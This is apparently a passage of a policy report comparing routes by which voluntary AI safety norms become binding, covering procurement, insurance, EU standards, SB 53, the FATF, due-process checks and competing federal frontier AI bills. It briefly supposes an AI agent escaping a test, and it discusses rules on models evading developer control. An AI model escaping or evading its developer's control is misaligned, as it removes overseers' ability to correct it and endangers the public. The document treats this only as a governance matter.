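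Governments could adopt graded evaluations even without a choke point. Teams from several countries could examine whether a state requires developers to report serious incidents, whether it has staff able to test a model, and whether anyone has ever used those powers. The last question matters most, because the FATF's history suggests that countries will pass laws faster than they enforce them. The evaluators would also need definite standards to grade against. The FATF's forty recommendations drew on banking practices that regulators already understood, but experts still disagree about which AI safeguards work.

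A list would be harder to apply to AI. The FATF's lists have put the most pressure on countries that depend on foreign banks more than those banks depend on them. The most capable AI models come mainly from companies in the United States and China. Other countries could not easily cut off either one, and either could block a listing in any body that decided by consensus. A list could still stop a developer from moving to a country with weak rules, but it would do little about existing developers unless the United States and China agreed to let others evaluate them.

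## Whether the indirect route brings useful safety requirements sooner

Supporters of voluntary norms say these norms work faster than legislation. That could mean that a text is available sooner, that ignoring it has consequences sooner, or that fewer people are harmed. A norm can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, governments under pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) passed laws quickly, but nobody has shown that money laundering fell.

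### How to measure each kind of speed

Here, a text counts as existing once someone has published a version specific enough for an outsider to check whether a company follows it. A promise to "advance privacy" does not qualify, because almost any conduct would satisfy it.

A text begins to have consequences on the first day an organisation could lose a contract, market access or a legal defence, or be fined, for ignoring it. A stricter measure is the first day one of these things actually happens to an organisation. The second date can be long after the first, because a buyer may write a norm into its contracts and then do little to check compliance for years, as the Pentagon did with SP 800-171.

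Harm is much harder to measure. Researchers would need to know how often serious incidents happened before and after a norm took hold, both at the organisations it affected and at similar ones it did not. California will publish its first anonymised summary of AI incidents in 2027, but a comparison group will be hard to find because the same few developers sell their models in nearly every state.

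The table therefore covers only the time from text to consequence. It counts a bill or a draft contract clause as a first text.

| Text | Route | First published | First consequence | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171 | Contracts | June 2015 | In defence contracts, August 2015 | 2 |
| GSA's AI clause | Contracts | March 2026 | Mandatory in new contracts, October 2026 | 7 |
| EU code of practice | EU law | July 2025 | Commission can fine developers, August 2026 | 13 |
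| EN 18286, on quality management | EU law | July 2026 | High-risk duties apply, December 2027 (scheduled) | 17 |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Reference in a statute | July 2024 | Part of a defence in Texas, January 2026 | 17 |
| Company safety frameworks | Statute enforcing company policies | September 2023 | SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 27 |
| Cybersecurity Framework | Presidential order | February 2014 | Agencies must use it, May 2017 | 39 |
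| FATF recommendations | International pressure | 1990 | First list of uncooperative countries, 2000 | About 120 |
| AIUC-1 | Insurance | 2025 | No reported loss of cover | None yet |
| White House AI commitments | Pledge | July 2023 | No reported penalty | None yet |
| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights | Pledge, then a draft bill | February 2012 | None | Never |
| SB 53 | Ordinary statute | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
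| EU AI Act, banned uses | Ordinary statute | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Ordinary statute | April 2021 | December 2027 (scheduled) | 79 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Ordinary statute | April 2024 | None; replaced before it took effect | Never |

Contracts were the fastest route, but SB 53 took less time than any of the voluntary texts outside the two contract cases, so a legislature is not always slower. California had a head start because legislators had already debated an earlier bill, SB 1047. Counting from that bill's start in February 2024, the process took 23 months. Companies had also spent two years writing the frameworks that SB 53 made compulsory, so the law is partly a success for the voluntary route.

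The choice of starting date also matters for the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST spent a year drafting it after President Obama ordered it, and counting that year raises the total from 39 months to 51. On the other hand, Liu points out that in 2016 officials reorganised the yearly audits of agencies' security around the framework's five functions, so agencies had a reason to follow it before the 2017 order.

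### What the table cannot show

Most of these cases are in the table because the norm became binding, and histories of ignored guidelines are rare, so the table is not a random sample.

Looking only at the norms and bills that become binding can make the voluntary route seem more effective than it is. Suppose governments and companies publish 100 voluntary norms, and 10 become binding after one year while the rest never do. Suppose also that legislators introduce 100 bills, and 40 become law after three years. The successful norms became binding three times as fast as the successful bills, but after three years the voluntary route has produced 10 binding requirements and legislation has produced 40.

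Nobody knows the real proportions for AI. Many bills also fail. According to Liu, the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require companies to review the risks of some AI systems before deployment, has not received a floor vote since Senator Ed Markey introduced it in 2024.

The table also gives all consequences equal weight. A defence supplier can lose its only customer by ignoring SP 800-171, whereas a Texas company that ignores NIST's AI guidance loses one of several ways to defend itself.

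### What voluntary norms achieve before they harden

If companies kept their voluntary promises, it would matter much less how long the promises took to become binding. In the most detailed check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined the commitments that companies made from July 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems, and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

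The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. The 17 percent figure must be closer to the true average, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed about 21 percent. Companies did next worst on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, with an average of 34.4 percent.

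The highest average, 92.2 percent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Half of the companies did not make models that produce either, so they kept this promise without doing anything. The eight that made such models averaged 83.9 percent.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because most of them did not require it to publish evidence, and it may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. High scores also don't prove that the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

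At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set limits on acceptable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that existed at the time against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Nine companies scored zero for their commitments to look for risks nobody had yet identified. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores cover companies' written frameworks rather than their actual practices.

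Some promises became weaker between versions. In February 2025 xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly as AI doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. It replaced that measure with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to check.

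The newest audit, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts gave Anthropic a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. They also found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. The grades therefore depend on judgement, but anyone can check the weakened pledges by comparing the published versions.

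#### How many norms have any enforcement

Most voluntary AI norms have no publicly stated means of enforcement. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez and Marchant report that only about 30 percent of the 634 soft law programmes they surveyed, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That figure overstates how many programmes can be enforced, because it includes internal committees and procedures that a company can ignore without penalty. The survey also did not track which programmes later became binding.

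Marchant still favours soft law. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he argues that it works better when people consider it legitimate and when someone can enforce it indirectly. Indirect enforcement is a way of hardening voluntary norms, so his argument supports them mainly where a buyer, insurer or regulator is ready to enforce them.

More recent evidence from governments is similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 101 official documents and found that governments relied on soft law more than any other type. Only 32 recommendations, 8 percent of all provisions that called for action, came from a body with the power to enforce them. Most provisions that used the word "must" were outside hard law.

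### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

The Obama administration tried to turn a voluntary norm into a statute and failed. In February 2012 the White House published a report that listed seven privacy rights for consumers. These included control over what data companies collect and clear information about how they use it (Hunton Privacy Blog, *White House Announces Its Highly Anticipated Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights*, 2012). President Obama said he would work with Congress to put the rights into law.

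The plan's prospects looked good. Cameron Kerry, who led the task force behind it, recalls support from businesses and privacy advocates in *Why protecting privacy is a losing game today* (2018). Senators John Kerry, a Democrat, and John McCain, a Republican, had already introduced a commercial privacy bill of rights.

Until Congress acted, companies and advocates were to negotiate a voluntary code of conduct for each industry. The Commerce Department ran talks on mobile apps and then on facial recognition. In June 2015 privacy groups walked out of the facial recognition talks because companies would not agree to get people's consent before identifying them in public.

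The administration had already published its draft bill on February 27, 2015. The White House's *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act of 2015* (2015) would have turned the codes into law indirectly. A company that followed an FTC-approved code would have had a safe harbour from prosecution. Companies that broke the law could have faced civil penalties of up to $25 million in cases brought by the FTC, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2015). State attorneys general could only have asked a court to stop the conduct, and the bill gave individuals no right to sue.

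Business groups said the bill would hold back innovation. Advocates said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objected that the safe harbour relied on code-writing talks that were "a failed process". Within days a law firm's note, *President's Controversial Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act Informs Federal Privacy Dialogue*, called the bill "almost certainly a non-starter". No member of Congress introduced it.

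Privacy bills could find sponsors that year. Two months after the administration's draft, six Democratic senators backed a narrower bill, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Privacy Protection Act of 2015* (2015), but it died in committee. The administration's draft ran into trouble more specifically because it included penalties and overrode state laws, which let businesses and advocates see what each would lose. Both had supported the principles in 2012, when they risked nothing by doing so.

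Kerry argues that legislation elsewhere later changed companies' minds. By 2018 they faced a new EU data protection law and a growing number of state laws, including a broad one in California. This made a single federal law more attractive to them, but Congress has still not passed one. *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (Kerry, 2026) describes a Republican-led draft that would override many state privacy laws and has deepened the old disagreements.

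### Does control of the money explain which norms harden?

Liu attributes the difference between the two American cases to who controlled the money. The President could require agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework, and the White House budget office could flag or cut the technology budgets of agencies that did badly. But the government was not Facebook's customer and did not fund Google, so it had no similar power over how they treated consumers' data.

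This fits the fastest rows in the table, but comparing two cases cannot prove much, especially since privacy was also the more divisive subject. Liu gives no example of an agency that lost money for ignoring the framework.

Other cases show that a norm can become binding without government money. California did not have to buy anything from OpenAI to make the company follow its own safety framework. The EU controls access to its market, large banks control access to dollar payments, and fire insurers helped to spread electrical standards. Control of the money is also not enough by itself. The US government buys a great deal of AI, but almost four years after NIST published its AI framework, federal agencies still have no general duty to use it.

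A better explanation is that norms become binding quickly when someone already controls something holdouts need, usually money, and is willing to withhold it without a new law. Norms that become binding this way can be unstable, because whoever set the condition can change it just as quickly, as the White House did with its 2024 memo on buying AI.

### Tested text or entrenched weakness

Liu argues that voluntary norms help regulators build technical skills and give legislators a starting point. Stelling and colleagues offer some of the best evidence for this. They combined the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and got 54 percent, three times the median. Legislators could therefore require much stronger frameworks using only commitments that at least one company has already made. A developer that called such a commitment impossible would have to explain why a competitor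 had accepted it.

Pasqua's international example is the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which grew out of several years of consultations and non-binding guidance and opened for signature in September 2024. But both examples show only that drafters reused ideas. A clause that has been in a company's policy for two years may never have been used in a real emergency, so calling it "tested" is usually an overstatement.

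#### Weak requirements

Critics fear that early norms lock in low standards. SB 53 partly supports this concern, because it made companies' frameworks enforceable without setting a minimum for most of their contents. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks suit companies' internal learning better than outside accountability, since regulators can do little with phrases such as "may consider". In early 2026, after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. It explained its reasons at length, and the law does not forbid such a change.

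Competition can make this worse. Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if its competitors have weaker ones. If one company lowers its standard, a second can cite the first as justification, and a third can cite both. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that competitive pressure erodes voluntary commitments in this way. A statutory minimum would stop this decline, provided that legislators did not copy the same clause into the law.

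Lock-in can also come from the market for compliance. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes competing standards and certificates that overlap, raise companies' costs and tie users to whichever scheme they chose first. But weak norms do not always last. California published recommendations for stricter rules less than 14 months after the governor signed SB 53.

#### Large firms

The evidence on large firms is mixed. In Wang's audit, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten signatories. The forum publishes advice on carrying out such commitments, which may have helped. But all six were among the first seven companies to sign, so they may have agreed to promises that suited them. Wang and colleagues think some commitments made little sense for later signatories. For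 example, companies that mostly do not develop models promised to protect model weights.

But larger companies do not always have better policies. In Stelling's audit, G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 38 percent for how it governs risk, while Google DeepMind scored 12 percent. A law can also protect small companies more directly than a pledge can. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for large developers.

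#### Pressure for a statute

A voluntary norm may also persuade legislators that they do not need to act. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on AI regulation, reports that many organisations used their own guidance to argue against binding rules, but this does not show whether the argument worked. There is better evidence from privacy policy. In 2018, Senator John Thune, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that many colleagues had been "willing to defer to tech companies' efforts to regulate themselves".

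Self-regulation was only one reason for the deadlock in Congress, which continued after many companies had begun to ask for a federal law. Voluntary AI commitments also did not stop California, New York or Illinois from legislating. The companies' frameworks may have made those states' laws easier to pass, because legislators could ask developers to do what they had already promised. But this also made the laws weaker, since a state that starts from companies' promises will find it hard to demand much more than the companies have offered.

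## How to check a route for due process and repair what is missing

A requirement can arrive quickly and work well even though nobody affected by it had a say. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons people can have to accept a rule. A rule has input legitimacy if they or their representatives helped to make it, and output legitimacy if it solves a problem they share.

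Defenders of voluntary norms mostly argue that the norms work, while critics mostly argue that too few people took part in making them. Popa Tache and Săraru, writing about banking standards for Völkerrechtsblog, want both effective regulation and wider participation. There is very little evidence that AI safety norms work, so until there is more, their defenders have to rely mainly on how people made and apply the norms.

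Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart offered a way to judge that in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005). They observed that bodies such as ISO and the Basel Committee, which writes banking standards, do much of the work of national agencies without the procedures that national law imposes on those agencies. They proposed holding such bodies to the usual standards of administrative law, including transparency, participation, reasoned decisions and review. They did not think this alone would make a global body democratic.

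### Eight questions to ask of any norm

1. Who authorised it? Look for a statute or an elected official's order that covers this particular norm. A general power to buy goods or license insurers is weaker evidence than a vote on the text.
2. Who took part in writing it? A list of names and employers is better evidence than the number of comments.
3. Is the text free to read? Check the annexes and later editions too, and whether people could read the drafts while there was still time to change them.
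4. Did the authors give reasons? Adequate reasons answer the main objections instead of restating the norm's aims.
5. Can those bound by it appeal to someone independent? An appeal that takes two years is of little use to a company that will run out of money in six months.
6. Can outsiders harmed by weak rules object? A job applicant rejected by a badly tested system would benefit from a stricter norm, but does not have to comply with it and so may have no standing to complain.
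7. Who can repeal it? Find out whether that person or body must act in public, and whether voters can remove them.
8. When does it lapse? Look for an end date, or at least a date by which someone must review the norm.

The answers should describe the norm as people now enforce it, because NIST may have consulted widely on a text as advice without asking whether it should be compulsory. Adding the answers up into a score makes little sense, because a unanimous vote in a legislature does not help a company that cannot correct a factual mistake about its own product.

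### Six routes compared

The table gives the usual answers, but individual norms differ. The incorporation column describes American federal agencies, and the column on company-policy laws describes California's SB 53.

| Question | Contracts | Insurance | Incorporation | EU standards | Company-policy laws | FATF-style review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The President or an agency, under general powers | Nobody elected, though state regulators review many forms | An agency, under a statute | Legislators set the duty; the Commission lists the standard | The legislature, but the company picks the content | Member governments; legislatures pass the national laws |
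| Who took part? | Mostly contractors | Insurers | A private committee, then anyone who comments | Experts from national standards bodies | The company | Officials of member governments |
| Free to read? | Usually, but many military agreements are secret | Many policy forms, but few underwriting rules | Often not | On request, after listing | Yes, with redactions | Yes |
| Reasons given? | Not always | Rarely | Yes, by the agency | Few by the committee | For material changes | Yes, in evaluations |
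| Can those bound appeal? | Main contractors can; subcontractors usually cannot | Over a rejected claim, but not a refusal of cover | Yes, in court | Against a regulator's decision; rarely against the standard | Yes, in court | Not to anyone independent |
| Can outsiders object? | In comments, if the agency takes any | Only to the state regulator | In comments, and sometimes in court | Mostly through Parliament, a government or the Ombudsman | Only by tipping off the attorney general | In occasional consultations |
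| Who can repeal it? | The agency, the President or Congress | The insurer | The agency or Congress | The Commission can withdraw the listing | The company can rewrite its policy; legislators can repeal the law | FATF members; legislatures can repeal national laws |
| When does it lapse? | When the contract ends | Usually each year | No date | No date | No date, but a yearly review | No date |

The FATF column shows a route with elected backing but no independent appeal. South Africa's legislators voted for the 2022 Act, and South Africans can challenge it in their own courts. But neither the legislators nor the courts could overturn the grades that had made the Act urgent. Small defence suppliers are in a similar position. Congress asked for the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme, but a subcontractor usually cannot take a dispute to the government.

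Insurance does badly on most of the questions but well on the last, because policies usually expire every year. Expiry is less of a safeguard than it looks, though, because the norm continues if every insurer offers the same wording at renewal.

In the column on company-policy laws, the company that must follow the rule can also rewrite it. A developer under SB 53 therefore gets generous due process, while people endangered by a weak policy get almost none, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under that law.

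Outsiders do poorly on every route, as they do under ordinary American regulation. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court said that people who are not themselves the object of a government action usually find it "substantially more difficult" to establish the right to sue over it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), it held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision to leave a law unenforced. There are exceptions. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a state successfully challenged the agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. But a company that finds a safety rule too strict can generally get into court much more easily than a person who finds it too weak.

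### Defences of indirect rulemaking

#### The executive is elected

This defence works best when a President gives instructions to federal agencies, as with the 2017 order on cybersecurity, and less well when the instructions reach private companies. Voters choose a President on many issues at once, and a President in a second term will not face them again. Voters also cannot judge a text that officials keep secret, such as the testing framework of August 2026. Winning an election does not give a President unlimited power over private business either. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). Insurers and private standards bodies cannot use this defence.

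#### Legislatures can override

Colorado's legislature removed outside standards from its AI law. Cancelling such a rule is much harder for Congress, which needs a new law to cancel a contract clause or an executive order. If the President vetoes that law, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override. Congress used to write statutes that let a single chamber cancel an executive decision, but the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

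Legislators' silence is therefore weak evidence that they agree. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The defence is stronger where officials must put a norm before legislators by a fixed date, because then at least somebody has to decide.

#### Firms may walk away

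A company with many possible customers can often refuse one customer's terms, as Anthropic did, but a supplier with only one customer cannot. Even when a supplier can leave, the people its product affects usually have no such choice, just as a job applicant does not choose which software the employer uses.

Easy exit can also make a bad norm last longer. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation loses the people most likely to press it to improve. If the most careful AI vendors stop selling to an agency with weak safety terms, the remaining vendors have little reason to ask for stronger ones.

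#### Ordinary statutes are lobbied too

Mueller and Yoo make this argument more generally by comparing private standards with real regulation instead of an ideal. They point out that the qualities of an ideal regulator, such as accountability, expertise and speed, conflict. Democratic procedures take time, and the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's.

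This is the hardest of the four defences to answer. Lobbying helped to weaken SB 53, but anyone can look up its drafts and recorded votes. A person who objects to an underwriter's private checklist has no such public record to consult. Companies influence both statutes and voluntary norms, so the comparison should be between a lobbied statute and a lobbied norm.

Liu cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Liu takes this as a reason to doubt that voluntary norms alone can reassure the public. But the figure could equally count against statutes, and it does not show whether people would trust companies or insurers more.

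### Repairs and what they cost

A legislative vote after a trial period gives a norm the authorisation that most indirect routes lack. But it takes up scarce floor time, and a useful norm may fail because legislators disagree about something else in the same bill. The Obama administration's privacy principles had wide support until officials put them into a draft law.

Sunset dates, on which a rule ends unless someone renews it, can force that vote. They also help the rule's opponents, who only have to do nothing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share data about cyberattacks, lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a budget deadlock. It ended without a majority having to reject it, and Congress did not revive it until November.

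When a law cites a fixed edition of a standard, the private committee that writes the standard can't change the law on its own, but the edition goes out of date. Legislators can limit this problem by requiring an agency to review the edition every two years, though the agency then needs staff who understand the standard.

Making standards free to read costs money, though not a great deal. If 20,000 people and companies (an invented figure) would otherwise have bought ISO/IEC 42001 at 225 Swiss francs each, a government could replace all of that income for 4.5 million francs. The cost would grow if every AI law named a dozen standards.

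A comment period of 30 to 60 days delays a norm by at least that long, and officials need more time to answer the comments. GSA's second draft of its AI clause suggests the delay can be worthwhile. In a real emergency, an agency can act first and take comments afterwards, provided the rule expires if the agency never replies to them.

Publishing conflicts of interest is probably the easiest repair. Committee members would list their employers, clients and relevant shareholdings. The committee might lose some experts who would rather leave than disclose a client. Disclosure does not remove a conflict, so it works best if the rules also bar members from voting on matters in which they have a direct stake.

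Funded seats for the public would give consumers and workers representatives who can afford to attend. The EU gives its trade union confederation €366,000 a year, and funding five groups at that rate would cost €1.83 million a year. The money would achieve more if the seats came with votes, which the EU's do not. It would also make the groups dependent on a government that can stop paying them if they embarrass it.

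An independent appeal panel needs money for salaries and expert advice, and a company can use an appeal to postpone a safety measure it simply dislikes. One compromise keeps the measure in force during the appeal but gives the panel only 30 days to decide.

Courts can also review a norm without declaring it binding. In *Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19, 2021), a French banking association objected to guidelines from the European Banking Authority. The EU's Court of Justice held that the guidelines had no binding effect, so nobody could sue directly to annul them. But it let national judges ask whether the guidelines were valid. Völkerrechtsblog cites the case as a sign that soft law can acquire legal force through consistent practice, which goes further than the Court did. The case is useful for AI norms because people got a judge to examine a text that was officially only advice.

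The easier repairs, such as free texts and published interests, make sense for almost any norm. A vote and an independent appeal become necessary once refusing the norm could shut a company out of its market or people depend on the norm for protection.

### A trial period with an end date

The norm, dates and figures in this example are invented. A federal agency wants frontier developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The President orders a two-year trial instead of calling reporting "not optional", as the White House task force did in October 2026. During the trial, no agency may penalise a developer for declining to report. Afterwards, no agency may require reports on the basis of the norm unless Congress has enacted it.

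| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 15, 2027 | The agency publishes a draft that defines an incident, and invites comments for 45 days |
| March 1, 2027 | Comments close |
| May 3, 2027 | The agency publishes the final text, answers the main comments and starts the trial |
| May 3, 2028 | The agency publishes the first year's results: 9 of 12 developers filed 60 reports, and nobody was hurt in 48 of the incidents |
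| May 3, 2029 | The norm lapses unless Congress has enacted it |

Congress has a year to study the results before it must decide. The 48 harmless incidents matter most to that decision, because a law that covered only injuries would have missed them. Legislators should also ask whether the three developers that filed nothing had no incidents or preferred not to report them.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and its developer finds out at noon on May 10, 2029. If Congress has enacted the norm, the developer must report by noon on May 13. If the developer thinks the event does not qualify, it reports anyway and asks an independent panel to rule within 30 days. If Congress has not acted, the developer does not have to report.

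This repair could interrupt reporting. Developers filed 60 reports in a year, so if Congress passes the law six months late and companies stop reporting in the meantime, officials lose about 30 reports, one of which might have warned of something serious. The order could allow a single six-month extension if either chamber has already passed a bill. Unlimited extensions would defeat the purpose, because officials could keep the norm going without Congress ever voting on it.

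An end date in an executive order also has limits. A later President can remove it, and such orders usually state that they give nobody a right to sue. The end date would not bind insurers, who could keep the 72-hour limit as a condition of coverage. An injured person could also still cite the lapsed norm in court as evidence of what a careful developer does.

### Where federal legislation stands

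Several bills in Congress would replace voluntary norms with legal duties. Representative Lieu's bill would apply only to federal agencies. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a bill that would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme offering standardised and classified tests of advanced AI systems. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

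Anthropic has privately circulated a competing draft, which Politico published on October 16. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for developers' frameworks | The department has no power to set them |
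| Outside evaluators | The department licenses them | They register with the department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The department issues an order, and the developer can then seek a hearing and court review | The department must first persuade a federal court |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Overridden | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

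#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps SB 53's basic method but adds the minimum requirements that California left out. An Under Secretary of Commerce would write them through notice and comment within 180 days and review them every year. A developer would also have to explain how its framework incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices. Voluntary norms would therefore keep some influence, and companies would argue about which ones are widely accepted.

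Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the result. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate.

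The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing the two is a political judgement as much as a technical one, since a model may endanger people who don't benefit from it. A private verifier would make the judgement first. The Under Secretary could revoke the verifier's licence if its methods proved inadequate, which is more public control than EU legislators kept over each provider's choice of acceptable risk.

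The reporting duty is wider than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under that wording. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continues. The developer in the earlier example could save $120 million by breaking its framework. Six weeks of fines would total at most $42 million, so the penalty alone might still not deter it.

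The most detailed due process protections are in the section on emergency orders, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to state each order's basis and the conditions for ending it, and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The developer could then go to court. Anthropic had few of these protections when it received its export-control letter in June. Federal officials could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only under this section, but they could still cite a different danger and use another law.

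Two details weaken public control. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so the Senate would not vote on the person who writes the rules. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

The plan also depends on capable evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to a similar federal blueprint from OpenAI because its audits and severe-risk tests relied on methods that "do not yet exist". The Under Secretary could likewise end up licensing verifiers before anyone knows what a competent assessment looks like.

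#### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, but could not make payment depend on a favourable result.

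Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises the draft bill for lacking standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Hashim also objects that only Congress could strengthen the rules, even though Anthropic itself expects AI to advance very quickly. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, loss of containment and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

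The sharpest dispute is over the court's role. Judges would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft does not require judges to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. That objection is slightly overstated, because the department would first have to prove an imminent risk of mass casualties. But proving it could take time, and the public would bear the risk during the delay.

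Anthropic's draft does better than the FRONTIER Act on the checklist's fifth question, whether those bound by the rules can appeal, because a judge would rule before the developer lost anything. It does worse on protecting outsiders and keeping the rules up to date. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved first, since the government had shut the company out of its market without a hearing, but that experience does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

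The episode is also relevant to the defence that statutes are lobbied too. Anthropic drafted the bill and pitched it quietly, much as a company might influence a standards committee. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates attacked the text once it was public, and that within days the company said it would revise the wording on state laws. Publication led to this change, but the text became public only because somebody leaked the draft.

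#### State laws and the new Congress

Both proposals would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Jay Obernolte's office defends this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's summary of the July bill mentions no time limit, so the sponsors appear to have dropped a sunset date that would have made Congress revisit the override. LawAI, where Bullock works, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers.

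The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires then. Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by WilmerHale's count. The firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. Overriding a veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes, so a bill that President Trump opposed would need many Republican votes.

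Committees can act sooner than that. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how the Pentagon's relationships with AI developers have affected its buying. Hearings could reveal reasons officials never published, but changing the contract terms would still require an agency decision or a new law.
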